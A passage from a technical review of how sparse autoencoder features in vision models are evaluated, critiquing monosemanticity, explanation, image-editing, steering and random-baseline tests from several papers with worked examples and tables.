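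Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence that the AIS reflects how people perceive the quality of a concept, though they acknowledge that the sample is small. The interval is so wide that the true relationship could be weak or very strong. More importantly, the comparison is between images, but the AIS scores features. With only two features, both easy to name, the survey can't show whether features with a higher AIS are generally easier to understand. Testing the score would require features with a wide range of AIS values, including some that Gemma couldn't explain.

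### Do the scores agree with one another?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the AIS and the MS with each other and with measures of reconstruction, sparsity and dictionary structure. They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three vision models, three image collections and three types of SAE (ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit). Matching pursuit picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on the remainder, here 100 times.

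The scores did not correlate as expected. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and only one of those had the expected sign. Neither the MS nor the AIS correlated strongly with any other measure, and their correlation with each other was about -0.3 across the paper's 27 averages. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to show that an SAE is interpretable.

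The conclusion is reasonable, but this experiment supports it less strongly than it seems to, mainly because of how the researchers computed the MS. They divided the weighted sum of similarities by the number of all image pairs, as in the formula in an early version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The published version divides by the sum of the weights.

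In the example with the ducks and the boat, the published formula gives 0.51 however many other images the dataset contains. If there are 997 other images and the feature is inactive on all of them, there are 499,500 pairs, and the other formula gives 0.86 / 499,500, or about 0.000002. A feature can only get a high score from that formula if it is active on a large share of the images.

The averages for the three types of SAE show the effect:

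| Type of SAE | Features active on a patch | Average MS as computed | Average AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The MS falls with the share of active features, as one would expect from the formula even if the images were equally coherent in all three. The matching pursuit SAEs rank last on this version of the MS and first on the AIS, which contributes to the negative correlation.

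The choice of encoder also distorts the scores, because the researchers used a different one for each vision model they decomposed. The average MS was 0.051 with similarities from SigLIP, 0.012 with those from a supervised vision transformer, and 0.005 with those from DINOv2. Some of this tenfold range probably comes from the encoders, given Filus and Pokuciński's findings.

The formula may also explain two other results in the paper. The first is that the scores were far below those of Pach and colleagues, which Chiaburu and colleagues connect with training on patches instead of whole images. The second is that the raw neurons of DINOv2 had a higher MS than the SAE features (0.060 against 0.050 in the final layer) but a lower AIS (0.28 against 0.35). Neurons have a value on every image, so dividing by the number of all pairs favors them. The paper instead presents this result as another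 disagreement between the two scores.

#### How far the result reaches

The "sparsity" column in the paper's results gives the share of features that are active, as the paper notes, so a higher value means a denser code. This share correlated negatively with coherence, the highest cosine similarity between any two feature directions, so sparser SAEs tended to have more similar directions. Chiaburu and colleagues had expected sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions to go together.

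However, coherence is a fragile measure because it depends on a single pair of features. A dictionary of 12,288 features contains about 75 million pairs, and one duplicate is enough to raise its coherence to 1. Several TopK SAEs reached that value, but this doesn't show that their features generally pointed in similar directions.

All six ReLU SAEs trained on SigLIP and the supervised transformer have a coherence of 0.2111, and all three trained on DINOv2 have 0.3146, although the image collections differ. Dictionaries that learned their directions from different data would be very unlikely to match to four decimal places. Random directions would give values of about 0.2 and 0.3. The SAEs may therefore have started from the same random directions, and training may have barely changed them, in which case a third of the experiment concerns dictionaries that are close to random.

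These SAEs also use unusually many features. The ReLU type uses about 6,000 per patch and the TopK type about 2,400, compared with the 20 to 60 per image that are common elsewhere. A person couldn't read through that many features, and the scores of these SAEs may not carry over to sparser ones.

The dense codes also make "connectivity" uninformative as a measure. Connectivity is the share of feature pairs that are active together on at least one image. It was 1.0000 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it could hardly correlate with anything. Chiaburu and colleagues read these values as a first sign that the features are polysemantic, but a "dog" feature and a "grass" feature are active together on many photographs without either mixing concepts.

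Finally, the correlations are between averages for whole dictionaries, so they can't show whether a feature with a high MS also tends to have a high AIS within one dictionary. Someone reading an image's list of features would want to know this. The AIS averages also cover at most 200 features per SAE, chosen for their high average activation. A more direct test would be to compute both scores with the published formulas for the same few hundred features of a sparse SAE.

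### Why a feature can do well on one score and badly on the other

There are good reasons to expect some disagreement, even with better experiments. The MS depends on how similar whole images are to a vision model. The AIS depends on whether a short explanation, combined with captions, predicts where the feature is active. Some invented features show how the two can come apart:

| Feature responds to | MS | AIS |
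|---|---|---|
| Watermarks on all sorts of photographs | Low, because the photographs differ | High, if the captions mention the watermarks |
| A subtle feather pattern of one bird species | High, because the photographs look alike | Low, if the captions only mention brown feathers |
| Koalas and ice hockey | Medium | High, if the explanation names both |

The watermark feature stands for only one concept, but its MS would be among the lowest in the dictionary. Features for a colour, a camera effect or any small object that appears in many settings would also score low. These may be the most useful features for finding hidden cues in a classifier, so discarding everything with a low MS would be a mistake.

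The feather feature has the opposite problem. A caption describes a square of the picture in only a few sentences, and the explainer and simulator can't use details that the captioning model leaves out. Chiaburu and colleagues note that most of the common terms in their explanations were rather generic. A low AIS may therefore mean that the captions were too vague, that the language model was too weak, or that the feature has no clear meaning. The researchers suggest giving the images directly to a newer multimodal model, which would remove the need for captions.

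The third feature is polysemantic, but neither score reliably detects this. Suppose it is equally active on 50 koala pictures and 50 ice hockey pictures, and the similarity is 0.8 between pictures in the same group and 0 between pictures in different groups. About half of all pairs come from the same group, so the MS is about 0.4, well above the average of 0.23 for the best SAE in the table of Pach and colleagues' results. The AIS could be close to 1, because "koalas or ice hockey" is an accurate description.

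For a single feature, the images and explanation behind the scores are often more useful than the scores themselves. Grouping the active images by similarity would separate the koalas from the hockey players, and reading the explanation would show that it joins the two with "or". For the watermarks, a low MS and a high AIS would suggest looking for a small detail that very different images share.

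## Does changing the image or the feature confirm the label?

Most of the checks described so far compare a label with unedited images. Researchers can also test what makes a feature active by editing an image, for example by painting out a dog, and seeing whether the feature's activation changes. Or they can keep the image the same and change the feature's activation to test how it affects the model's output.

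A label can pass one test and fail the other, because an SAE uses different weights for the two. The encoder determines when a feature is active. The decoder's direction determines what changes in the embedding when someone raises the activation. The worked example with the dog and the snow contains both kinds of mismatch. Take a snowy landscape embedded at (0, 4, 0):

| Label | Editing the image | Editing the feature |
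|---|---|---|
| dog | Adding a dog moves the embedding to (3, 4, 0), but the feature stays at 0 | Raising the feature by 3 also gives (3, 4, 0), the embedding of a dog in snow |
| watermark | Adding a watermark switches the feature on | A dog-breed classifier that ignores the third entry gives the same answer as before |

The "dog" feature fails the image test because the encoder represents the new picture with "dog in snow" instead. Adding the dog also switches off the "snow" feature, although the snow is still there. The "watermark" feature passes the image test but has no effect on the classifier. This only means that the classifier doesn't use watermarks, so it is no reason to doubt the label.

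Someone reading the list of features for a photograph mainly needs labels that pass the image test, but controlling a model requires labels that pass the test of changing the feature.

### Matching features to annotations

Before editing any pictures, Klotz and colleagues had to decide which features were supposed to represent which concept. They didn't label features by eye. They used existing annotations: 312 attributes of birds in CUB, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They treated every feature as either on or off and compared it with each attribute using the F1 score:

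$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the feature's active images that have the attribute. Recall, $R$, is the share of images with the attribute on which the feature is active. The feature that responded only to Siamese cats, which make up 500 of the 5,000 cat pictures in its dataset, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 for "cat", so its F1 is only 0.18.

Matching each attribute with a single feature is harsh on SAEs that split a concept. One feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, with neither matching "striped belly" well. Klotz and colleagues therefore also built small groups of features with a procedure they call fully-binary matching pursuit:

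1. Pick the feature that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Cross off the images on which this feature is active.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the images that remain, and repeat.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the F1 of the group, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

The group counts as active when at least one of its members is. A false alarm from one member therefore stays in the result whatever features join later, so it pays to choose precise features first. The best rule for picking was the $F_{0.5}$ score, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. Suppose that images 1 to 6 out of ten show a striped belly:

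| Feature | Active on images | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 and 7–9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| B | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 4–6 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Picking by F1 starts with A and adds C to cover image 6. This group is also active on images 7 to 9, and its F1 is 0.80. Picking by $F_{0.5}$ gives B and C, which together cover the six images exactly.

Groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did in every type of SAE tested. But a person reading a list of features sees each one separately. If "striped belly" needs three features, a good match for the group doesn't justify giving each feature that label. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per group, they matched half of the bird attributes with five or fewer and a few with more than ten.

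The matching also starts with a concept and finds features for it, whereas a reader starts with a feature and works out its concept. With 80 object categories and at most three features for each, no more than 240 of a dictionary's 4,096 features can be matched. The other 94% or more don't affect the score. A high score means the dictionary has features for many of the annotated concepts, but most of its features could still be unreadable.

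Some of the matches were wrong. The four top images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, one of them without a visible ball. Features matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, but three of the four birds had the colour on their underparts. Klotz and colleagues also found mistakes in the annotations, including a striped breast that an annotator had missed. An edited picture can separate a ball from a tennis court, which matching alone can't do because the two nearly always appear together.

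### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues made two sets of image pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. For synCUB, they gave the model a photograph of a bird and a reference picture with a different attribute, and prompted it to change only that attribute. For example, a solid breast might become spotted while the bird's pose and background stay the same. For synCOCO, they used the model to remove an object, such as an umbrella or a car. They didn't add objects, because a car inserted in place of a table, for example, would look unrealistic.

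Such edits often go wrong. People rejected 36% of the 2,504 scene pairs that an automatic classifier had accepted, mostly because part of the object was still there. People checked all 2,534 pairs in the final synCOCO. In synCUB, which has 2,933 bird pairs, they reviewed only those the classifier had flagged. In a later blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so about a tenth of the unflagged pairs probably contain a faulty edit.

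The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond to the edit in the right direction. For each pair, a group of features gets +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average for the added attribute minus the average for the removed one:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

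With ten pairs, the results might be:

| Features matched to | Switch on | Switch off | No change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the added attribute | 6 | 1 | 3 | (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5 |
| the removed attribute | 1 | 4 | 5 | (1 − 4) / 10 = −0.3 |

The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. A perfect score would be 2 for the bird pairs but only 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is always zero. The two sets of scores are therefore on different scales.

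The score doesn't account for activation strength, so a feature that drops from 5 to 0.1 when an umbrella disappears counts as unchanged. Someone who sorts features by activation would see it fall to the bottom of the list, so the score can understate how useful the feature is for that purpose.

A separate measure covers the attributes that the edit was meant to leave alone. The groups matched to these attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, and it hardly inflates the perturbation score if the stray changes go in both directions and cancel out. But someone who used the groups to track ten untouched attributes of a bird would see about two appear or vanish after an edit to something else. The measure can't show whether the features are unstable or the editing model changed more than intended.

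### What happens as the dictionary grows

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. A larger SAE has more features that could match each attribute, so the best match improves even if the features are meaningless. To correct for this, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each matching score.

The corrected matching scores and the perturbation scores still came apart. These are the trends for CLIP:

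| Type of SAE | Birds: matching | Birds: response to edits | Scenes: matching | Scenes: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 features | Follows matching closely | Rises, then roughly level | Falls in larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows matching closely | Rises, then roughly level | Best at 2,048, but lower than the other types |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then roughly level | Falls in larger dictionaries |
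| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Rises until about 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK results on birds are the clearest warning against relying on annotations alone. The larger dictionaries contained features that agreed better with the annotations but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. Across all the SAEs for birds, however, better agreement went with a better response to edits. For scenes, the correlation between agreement and response was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

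One likely reason is that a large dictionary has room for features that respond to particular species. Suppose nearly all the birds with a red crown in a dataset are cardinals. A "cardinal" feature then matches "red crown" almost perfectly, but painting a red crown on a sparrow won't activate it. Klotz and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by checking whether the features that fail are active on only one or two species.

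They recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise, but this advice may not apply to other SAEs. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed bird embeddings less well as the dictionary grew, which suggests that the dictionaries were too large for the small amount of training data. The largest dictionary also had only 4,096 features, a fortieth of the number in Daujotas's first SAE. With DINOv2, the response to edits fell less, and on birds the Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to the largest size.

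To set an upper limit, Klotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each attribute directly on the annotated images' embeddings. These supervised probes matched the attributes much better than any SAE did, so the embeddings contain information about belly patterns and bill shapes that the SAEs don't isolate in one feature or a group of three. Part of this gap is expected, because a probe learns the best direction and threshold for its attribute from labelled examples, while an SAE is trained without labels. Still, a probe is the better choice for someone who has labelled images and wants to know whether an embedding contains a particular attribute.

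### Pictures generated from an edited embedding

Feature edits are easiest to judge when the result is a picture. Daujotas's first SAE, described in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, had 163,840 features, 128 for each of the 1,280 numbers in a CLIP embedding. He trained it on 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings, and 35% of the features were active on at least one of them. He edited an embedding, added back the reconstruction error, and gave the result to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that generates pictures from CLIP embeddings.

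Users of his online playground could change the time of day, add a second animal, or transfer the subject of one photograph to another. Some combined many edits and still got coherent pictures. An image usually had several active features for the same subject, but raising one of them far enough often changed the picture.

The icons, which show each feature's effect on a standard picture, use a more extreme edit, at 7.5 times the feature's maximum activation. One person rated 200 icons and judged 88% of them clear. Sampling error alone puts the true share between about 83% and 92%.

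#### How far outside the normal range the icons are

An invented example gives an idea of the size of this edit. Suppose that the standard picture's centred embedding has a length of 10, that the feature's highest activation on any real image is 4, and that its direction is at right angles to the embedding:

| Activation added | Length of the edited embedding | Share of its squared length from the feature |
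|---|---|---|
| 4 (the maximum) | 10.8 | 14% |
| 30 (7.5 times the maximum) | 31.6 | 90% |

At the maximum, the result is still mostly the embedding of the standard picture. At 7.5 times the maximum, it is mostly the feature's direction, and no photograph in the dataset has an embedding like it. The icon then shows what Kandinsky generates from little more than that direction. This helps identify roughly what the direction represents, but it doesn't show that the feature makes a visible difference at an ordinary strength.

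The icon also doesn't show when the feature is active, because Daujotas doesn't use the SAE's encoder to choose the direction he adds. Two features with the same direction and different encoders would have identical icons for the same added amount, even if one were active on all robins and the other only on robins in snow. An icon of a robin supports the label "robin" only when the feature's top images show robins too. Daujotas reports that the icon and top images agree for many features, but he doesn't give a rate.

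#### What the generator adds

Kandinsky was trained to generate plausible pictures, so it fills in details that the embedding doesn't specify. If a feature's direction represented only "orange breast", Kandinsky might still draw a whole robin, because its training images included many robins with orange breasts. The rater would see a clear change and might accept a label that is too specific. Diffusion models also start from random noise, so two pictures generated from the same embedding differ in ways unrelated to the feature.

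Strong edits can also make the generator fail. One user of the playground found that adding features tended to push the embedding far from anything the model could handle.

Daujotas's post doesn't report two controls that would make the icons much better evidence. The first is to add random directions of the same length and count how many of the resulting icons look meaningful. That number could well be high, because BERT's random directions produced coherent sets of sentences as often as its neurons did. The second is to show raters only the icon, without the label, and ask them to pick the feature's top images from four sets. Raters who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

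### Rebuilding the original picture

A generator has to fill in less detail if it receives more information. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes a decoder that turns all of a model's patch vectors back into an image. For the smaller CLIP model, these vectors contain 150,528 numbers, as many as there are colour values in the input picture, whereas Daujotas's generator received 1,280. After training the decoder, the researchers rotated the patch vectors in certain ways, and the colours of the reconstructed pictures shifted systematically.

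Gu and colleagues applied this idea to SAE features. They consider diffusion models less suitable for the task, partly because the repeated removal of noise makes it uncertain whether a picture faithfully shows the edited feature. Their method changes the vector $h_p$ of a patch as follows:

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of feature $k$ on the patch and $w_k$ is its direction. With an activation of 4, setting $\gamma$ to 2 adds another 4 units, 0 removes the feature, and −1 goes 4 units below zero. The edit covers only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation in the picture, with a minimum of four. The rest of the picture stays as it was, so a reader can compare versions of the same photograph.

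#### Do the edited pictures help to predict activations?

Gu and colleagues then asked whether these pictures help someone predict when the feature is active. This connects the two kinds of test, since the evidence comes from editing the feature and the prediction concerns unedited photographs. They used the task described earlier, in which GPT-5.6-Terra chooses which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of evidence added for DINOv3 features, compared with showing only the top images:

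| Added evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures | +1.9 | +1.1 | +1.0 | −3.3 |
| Photographs with low activations | +6.7 | +6.0 | +5.8 | +2.2 |
| Both | +8.5 | +7.1 | +6.9 | +1.5 |

Edited pictures helped a little on the bird and car datasets, and they still helped when the model also had ordinary photographs on which the feature was barely active. Those photographs helped three to six times as much as edited pictures on these datasets, and finding them took almost no effort. On ImageNet, edited pictures made DINOv3 predictions worse. With features from a second vision model, SigLIP 2, adding edited pictures to the other two kinds of evidence improved accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

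An edit may also fail to change the feature as intended. Gu and colleagues checked whether each edit moved the feature in the intended direction. For patch features, it did in 64.4% of cases, which is a modest result if chance would be 50%. A reader who labelled the feature from an image where the edit failed could be describing a side effect.

For class-token features, the agreement was 87.0%. The decoder can't use the class token, so Gu and colleagues had to change these features indirectly, through the patches. They calculated which patch features most influence a class-token feature and shifted the patches along a weighted combination of those features' directions. With 32 or more patch features, this changed the class-token feature more selectively than shifting the patches along the raw gradient, the direction that raises it fastest. Strong edits along the gradient soon ruined the image,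 and the class-token feature then stopped rising.

These edits are more reliable but harder to interpret, because they involve dozens of features at once. Raising one class-token feature for cars made the headlights taller and brighter. The pictures alone can't show whether the feature represents height, brightness or a type of headlight that is both tall and bright.

### Changing what the model predicts

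A feature edit can also go straight to a classifier, without a picture. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained a linear classifier to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB from CLIP's class token. They looked for features on part of a photograph, guessed from the top images what each represented, and suppressed it:

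| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker, which isn't blue |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, with a gray chest |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler, without a necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, which has no red |

These results are more specific than a drop in confidence, since each new species resembles the old one except for the suppressed property. They would be stronger if the classifier's second choice before the edit were also reported. If Clark's nutcracker was already the second choice for the blue jay, any edit that lowered the blue jay score enough would have produced the same answer. Suppressing an unrelated feature by the same amount would show whether this happened.

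Stevens and colleagues also trained a classifier to name what each image patch shows, using DINOv2's vectors. When they suppressed a "sand" feature across a beach photograph, the classifier relabeled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the other patches hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature in a street scene removed all the cars from the classifier's output, but it removed a van too. This suggests that the label "car" was too narrow, which people would be unlikely to notice from a gallery of cars.

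All of these are chosen examples. Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand and acknowledge that the method still requires this, so we don't know how often the test would confirm a label suggested by top images.

#### How many features have a specific effect

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, estimated how common such effects are. They set one feature at a time to a fixed value on every patch and measured how CLIP's output changed. The output was a probability for each of 5,000 words, based on how well the word matched the picture. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes in these probabilities. If the edit moves all the probability onto $n$ words equally, and these words had almost none before, the score is

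$$n \times \left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{n}$$

The score is 1 for a single word and 0.25 for four equally likely words. Joseph and colleagues called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten such words.

In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 of them moved all the probability to one word, as a "dragon" feature did. The share was typically 10–15% in CLIP's deeper layers, and similar for neurons. SAEs reached more concepts overall. A quarter of the features in the last layer could produce about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons. But the SAE has 64 times as many features as the model has neurons, so each neuron reached more words on average than each feature.

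The labels of the other 85–90% of features aren't necessarily wrong. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some features may not affect CLIP's output, some may work only together with others, and the vocabulary may have no word for the rest. They also used an activation of 150, a value beyond which nothing more changed, and many of the edits may therefore have produced vectors that never occur in CLIP in practice.

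A high score does not confirm a label either, because the score depends on how concentrated the effect is, regardless of what the words mean. A feature that raised only "carrot" and "organization" would count as highly steerable even though it is polysemantic.

#### Readable features and useful features

Research on language models also suggests that being easy to describe and having a useful effect are largely separate. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE on how well a model could use descriptions of its features to predict where they were active, and on how well the features could steer the language model's writing towards a concept. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was about 0.30. If no scores are tied, this means the SAE with the more predictable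 features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token, and it disappeared for those with 500 or more. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the features with the largest effect on the next token. These correlations compare whole SAEs on text, so they don't show how the two properties relate for individual vision features.

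### Running both tests on the same features

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a design that edits both the image and the feature. The researcher trained an SAE on a convolutional network that identifies aircraft and picked eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cockpits. For the 50 patches on which each feature was most active, he did the following:

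- He blurred the patch in the photograph and, as a control, blurred a random patch elsewhere in the same photograph.
- He set the feature to zero inside the network and, as a control, set a random feature to zero instead.
- He also ran the network on the SAE's reconstruction with no feature removed, to measure how much damage the reconstruction does by itself.

Each control addresses an objection. Without the last one, for example, a wrong prediction after removing "landing gear" could be due to the SAE's reconstruction error. The paper concludes that the SAE reveals partly interpretable features that matter for recognising aircraft, but that the relevant information is often spread across several features and regions.

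However, the design can't confirm every label. One feature was active mainly on rear landing gear, sometimes on engines, and only on Boeing 737s. If editing either the image or the feature makes the network less confident that an aircraft is a 737, that result fits "landing gear" and "part of a 737" equally well. To tell these labels apart, researchers would need to edit a picture to put a 737's landing gear on another aircraft, as Klotz and colleagues did with bird markings.

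An experiment by Joseph and colleagues comes closer to confirming a label in both directions, though for a group of features. CLIP is easily misled by writing, so a photograph of a dog with the word "tiger" on it may come out as a tiger. The researchers added misleading words to photographs and selected the last-layer features whose average activation rose by more than a set amount. They added features with similar directions, which brought the total to 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Then they set all of these to zero and measured how often CLIP classified pictures with misleading words correctly:

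| Test set | Unchanged CLIP | Features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | 79% |

Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Here, editing the image identified the features that respond to writing, and editing those features showed that CLIP relies on them when writing misleads it. Setting a feature to zero also keeps its activation within the normal range, unlike the extreme values used to produce the icons. But the result supports the label "writing" only for the 495 features as a group. Some were included because of their direction, without passing the image test, and anyone who finds one of them at the top of a list would still have to test it separately.

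## Would a different or an untrained dictionary look just as interpretable?

Suppose a photograph's strongest features are labelled "terrier", "grass" and "red collar", and each has a convincing gallery of images. If an SAE with random weights produced equally convincing features, the original ones would be poor evidence that training had found concepts in the embedding. If a second trained SAE produced "small dog", "lawn" and "leash", we couldn't tell whether "terrier" was a concept the vision model used or only a product of the first dictionary.

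Different controls test different parts of this problem:

- An untrained SAE has random weights but receives embeddings from a normal vision model. Comparing it with a trained SAE shows what the SAE's training adds.
- An SAE trained on a vision model with random weights shows what the vision model's own training adds. Wesp and colleagues used this control, and the resulting features were of little use for recognising anatomy.
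- A retrained SAE differs from the original only in its seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. It shows how much the features depend on chance.

### Why random features can have coherent images

In an untrained SAE, each feature responds to a random direction and is active on images whose embeddings lie far enough along it. The direction has no meaning, but the vision model already gives similar images similar embeddings, so if one terrier photograph lies far along the direction, others probably do too.

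A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Take embeddings of equal length and a feature with a random direction, with its threshold set so that it has a 1% chance of being active on any given image. If it is active on one image, its chance of being active on a second depends on how similar their embeddings are:

| Cosine similarity of the two embeddings | Chance that the feature is active on the second image |
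|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 54% |

A random feature's gallery can therefore have a theme that comes entirely from the vision model, much as the top sentences for random directions in BERT were coherent.

Klotz and colleagues measured how well SAE activations preserve which images are close to each other in the embedding space. An untrained SAE preserved this better than the trained SAEs did.

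### Which scores can tell that an SAE is untrained?

Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs with two controls: an untrained TopK SAE and random activations unrelated to the images. The average Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, hardly differed among them for either birds or everyday scenes. Agreement with human annotations was clearly lower for both controls. Their perturbation score, which measures whether matched features respond correctly to an edited image, was nearly zero. An edit can still switch random features on or off, but probably in the wrong direction about as often as the right one.

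The result for random activations is surprising because they don't depend on which images are similar. If they score about as well as trained features, the images that activate a typical trained feature must be hardly more alike than images picked at random. The small dictionaries may be partly responsible. An SAE that keeps 32 of 128 features activates each one on 25% of the images on average, and such a large group can't be very uniform. The average falls to 0.8% with 4,096 features, but the comparison combined all dictionary sizes.

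Pach and colleagues found much higher scores for SAE features than for CLIP's neurons, so the score can reflect some differences between units. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was not designed to evaluate a whole SAE. Their control is still a good reason to compare a high average score with that of an untrained SAE before accepting it.

Training does not guarantee a better match to the annotations either. JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 features, trained on DINOv2 embeddings of everyday scenes, matched the annotated objects barely better than an untrained SAE of the same size.

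### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a subtler control on two language models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They fixed one part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
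- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which texts activate a feature stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma, with 160 active features per token. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would give 0.50. Fact editing tests whether changing feature activations can change one fact in the model's output without changing related ones, for example making it place Paris in Japan while keeping its answer that Parisians speak French.

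| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 features at random from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did. GPT-4o-mini was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

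Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current scores therefore can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment of SAEs.

Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE slightly overstates the result. The paper's headline figures use the best baseline for each test, so the 0.69 for detection comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every test. In repeat tests with three seeds on several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 detection comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But the gaps were often small, which is worrying for scores that are supposed to show whether an SAE has learned anything.

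#### What is random in these baselines

The soft-frozen SAE scored well on interpretability even though its directions were nearly random, but its encoder, which determines what appears in a gallery, was still trained. The result therefore shows that a feature can have a readable gallery without a meaningful direction, but not that a completely random feature is readable.

The 0.8 limit also leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. However, raising the limit to 0.95 only lowered detection from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

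The frozen encoder is a closer equivalent to a random gallery. It did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

If a vision feature's direction is close to random, labeling it with the nearest word will give an arbitrary label, even when the feature's gallery is coherent.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that directions can stay close to their random starting values during normal training. After 5% of a JumpReLU SAE's training, most directions had barely changed, but explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. In the experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues, the most similar pairs of directions in the ReLU dictionaries had identical similarities across datasets. The JumpReLU result makes it more plausible that some of those dictionaries were also close to random.

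#### Recovering a known dictionary

Artificial data lets researchers check directly whether an SAE finds the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all 3,200 true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK found three, while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as one would expect in real data, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

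This test is hard because it has 32 features for every dimension. It also treats the features as independent, whereas real concepts such as dogs and leashes tend to appear together. But it shows that an SAE can rebuild vectors fairly well from the wrong features, and it suggests that rare concepts are the least likely to get their own feature.

#### The comparison on images

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes one small test on a vision model. Korznikov and colleagues took existing SAEs for four layers of a CLIP vision transformer and made random copies with the same architecture. From each SAE, they chose features active on fewer than 0.1% of images. For each feature, they displayed ImageNet pictures from four points in its activation range, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile.

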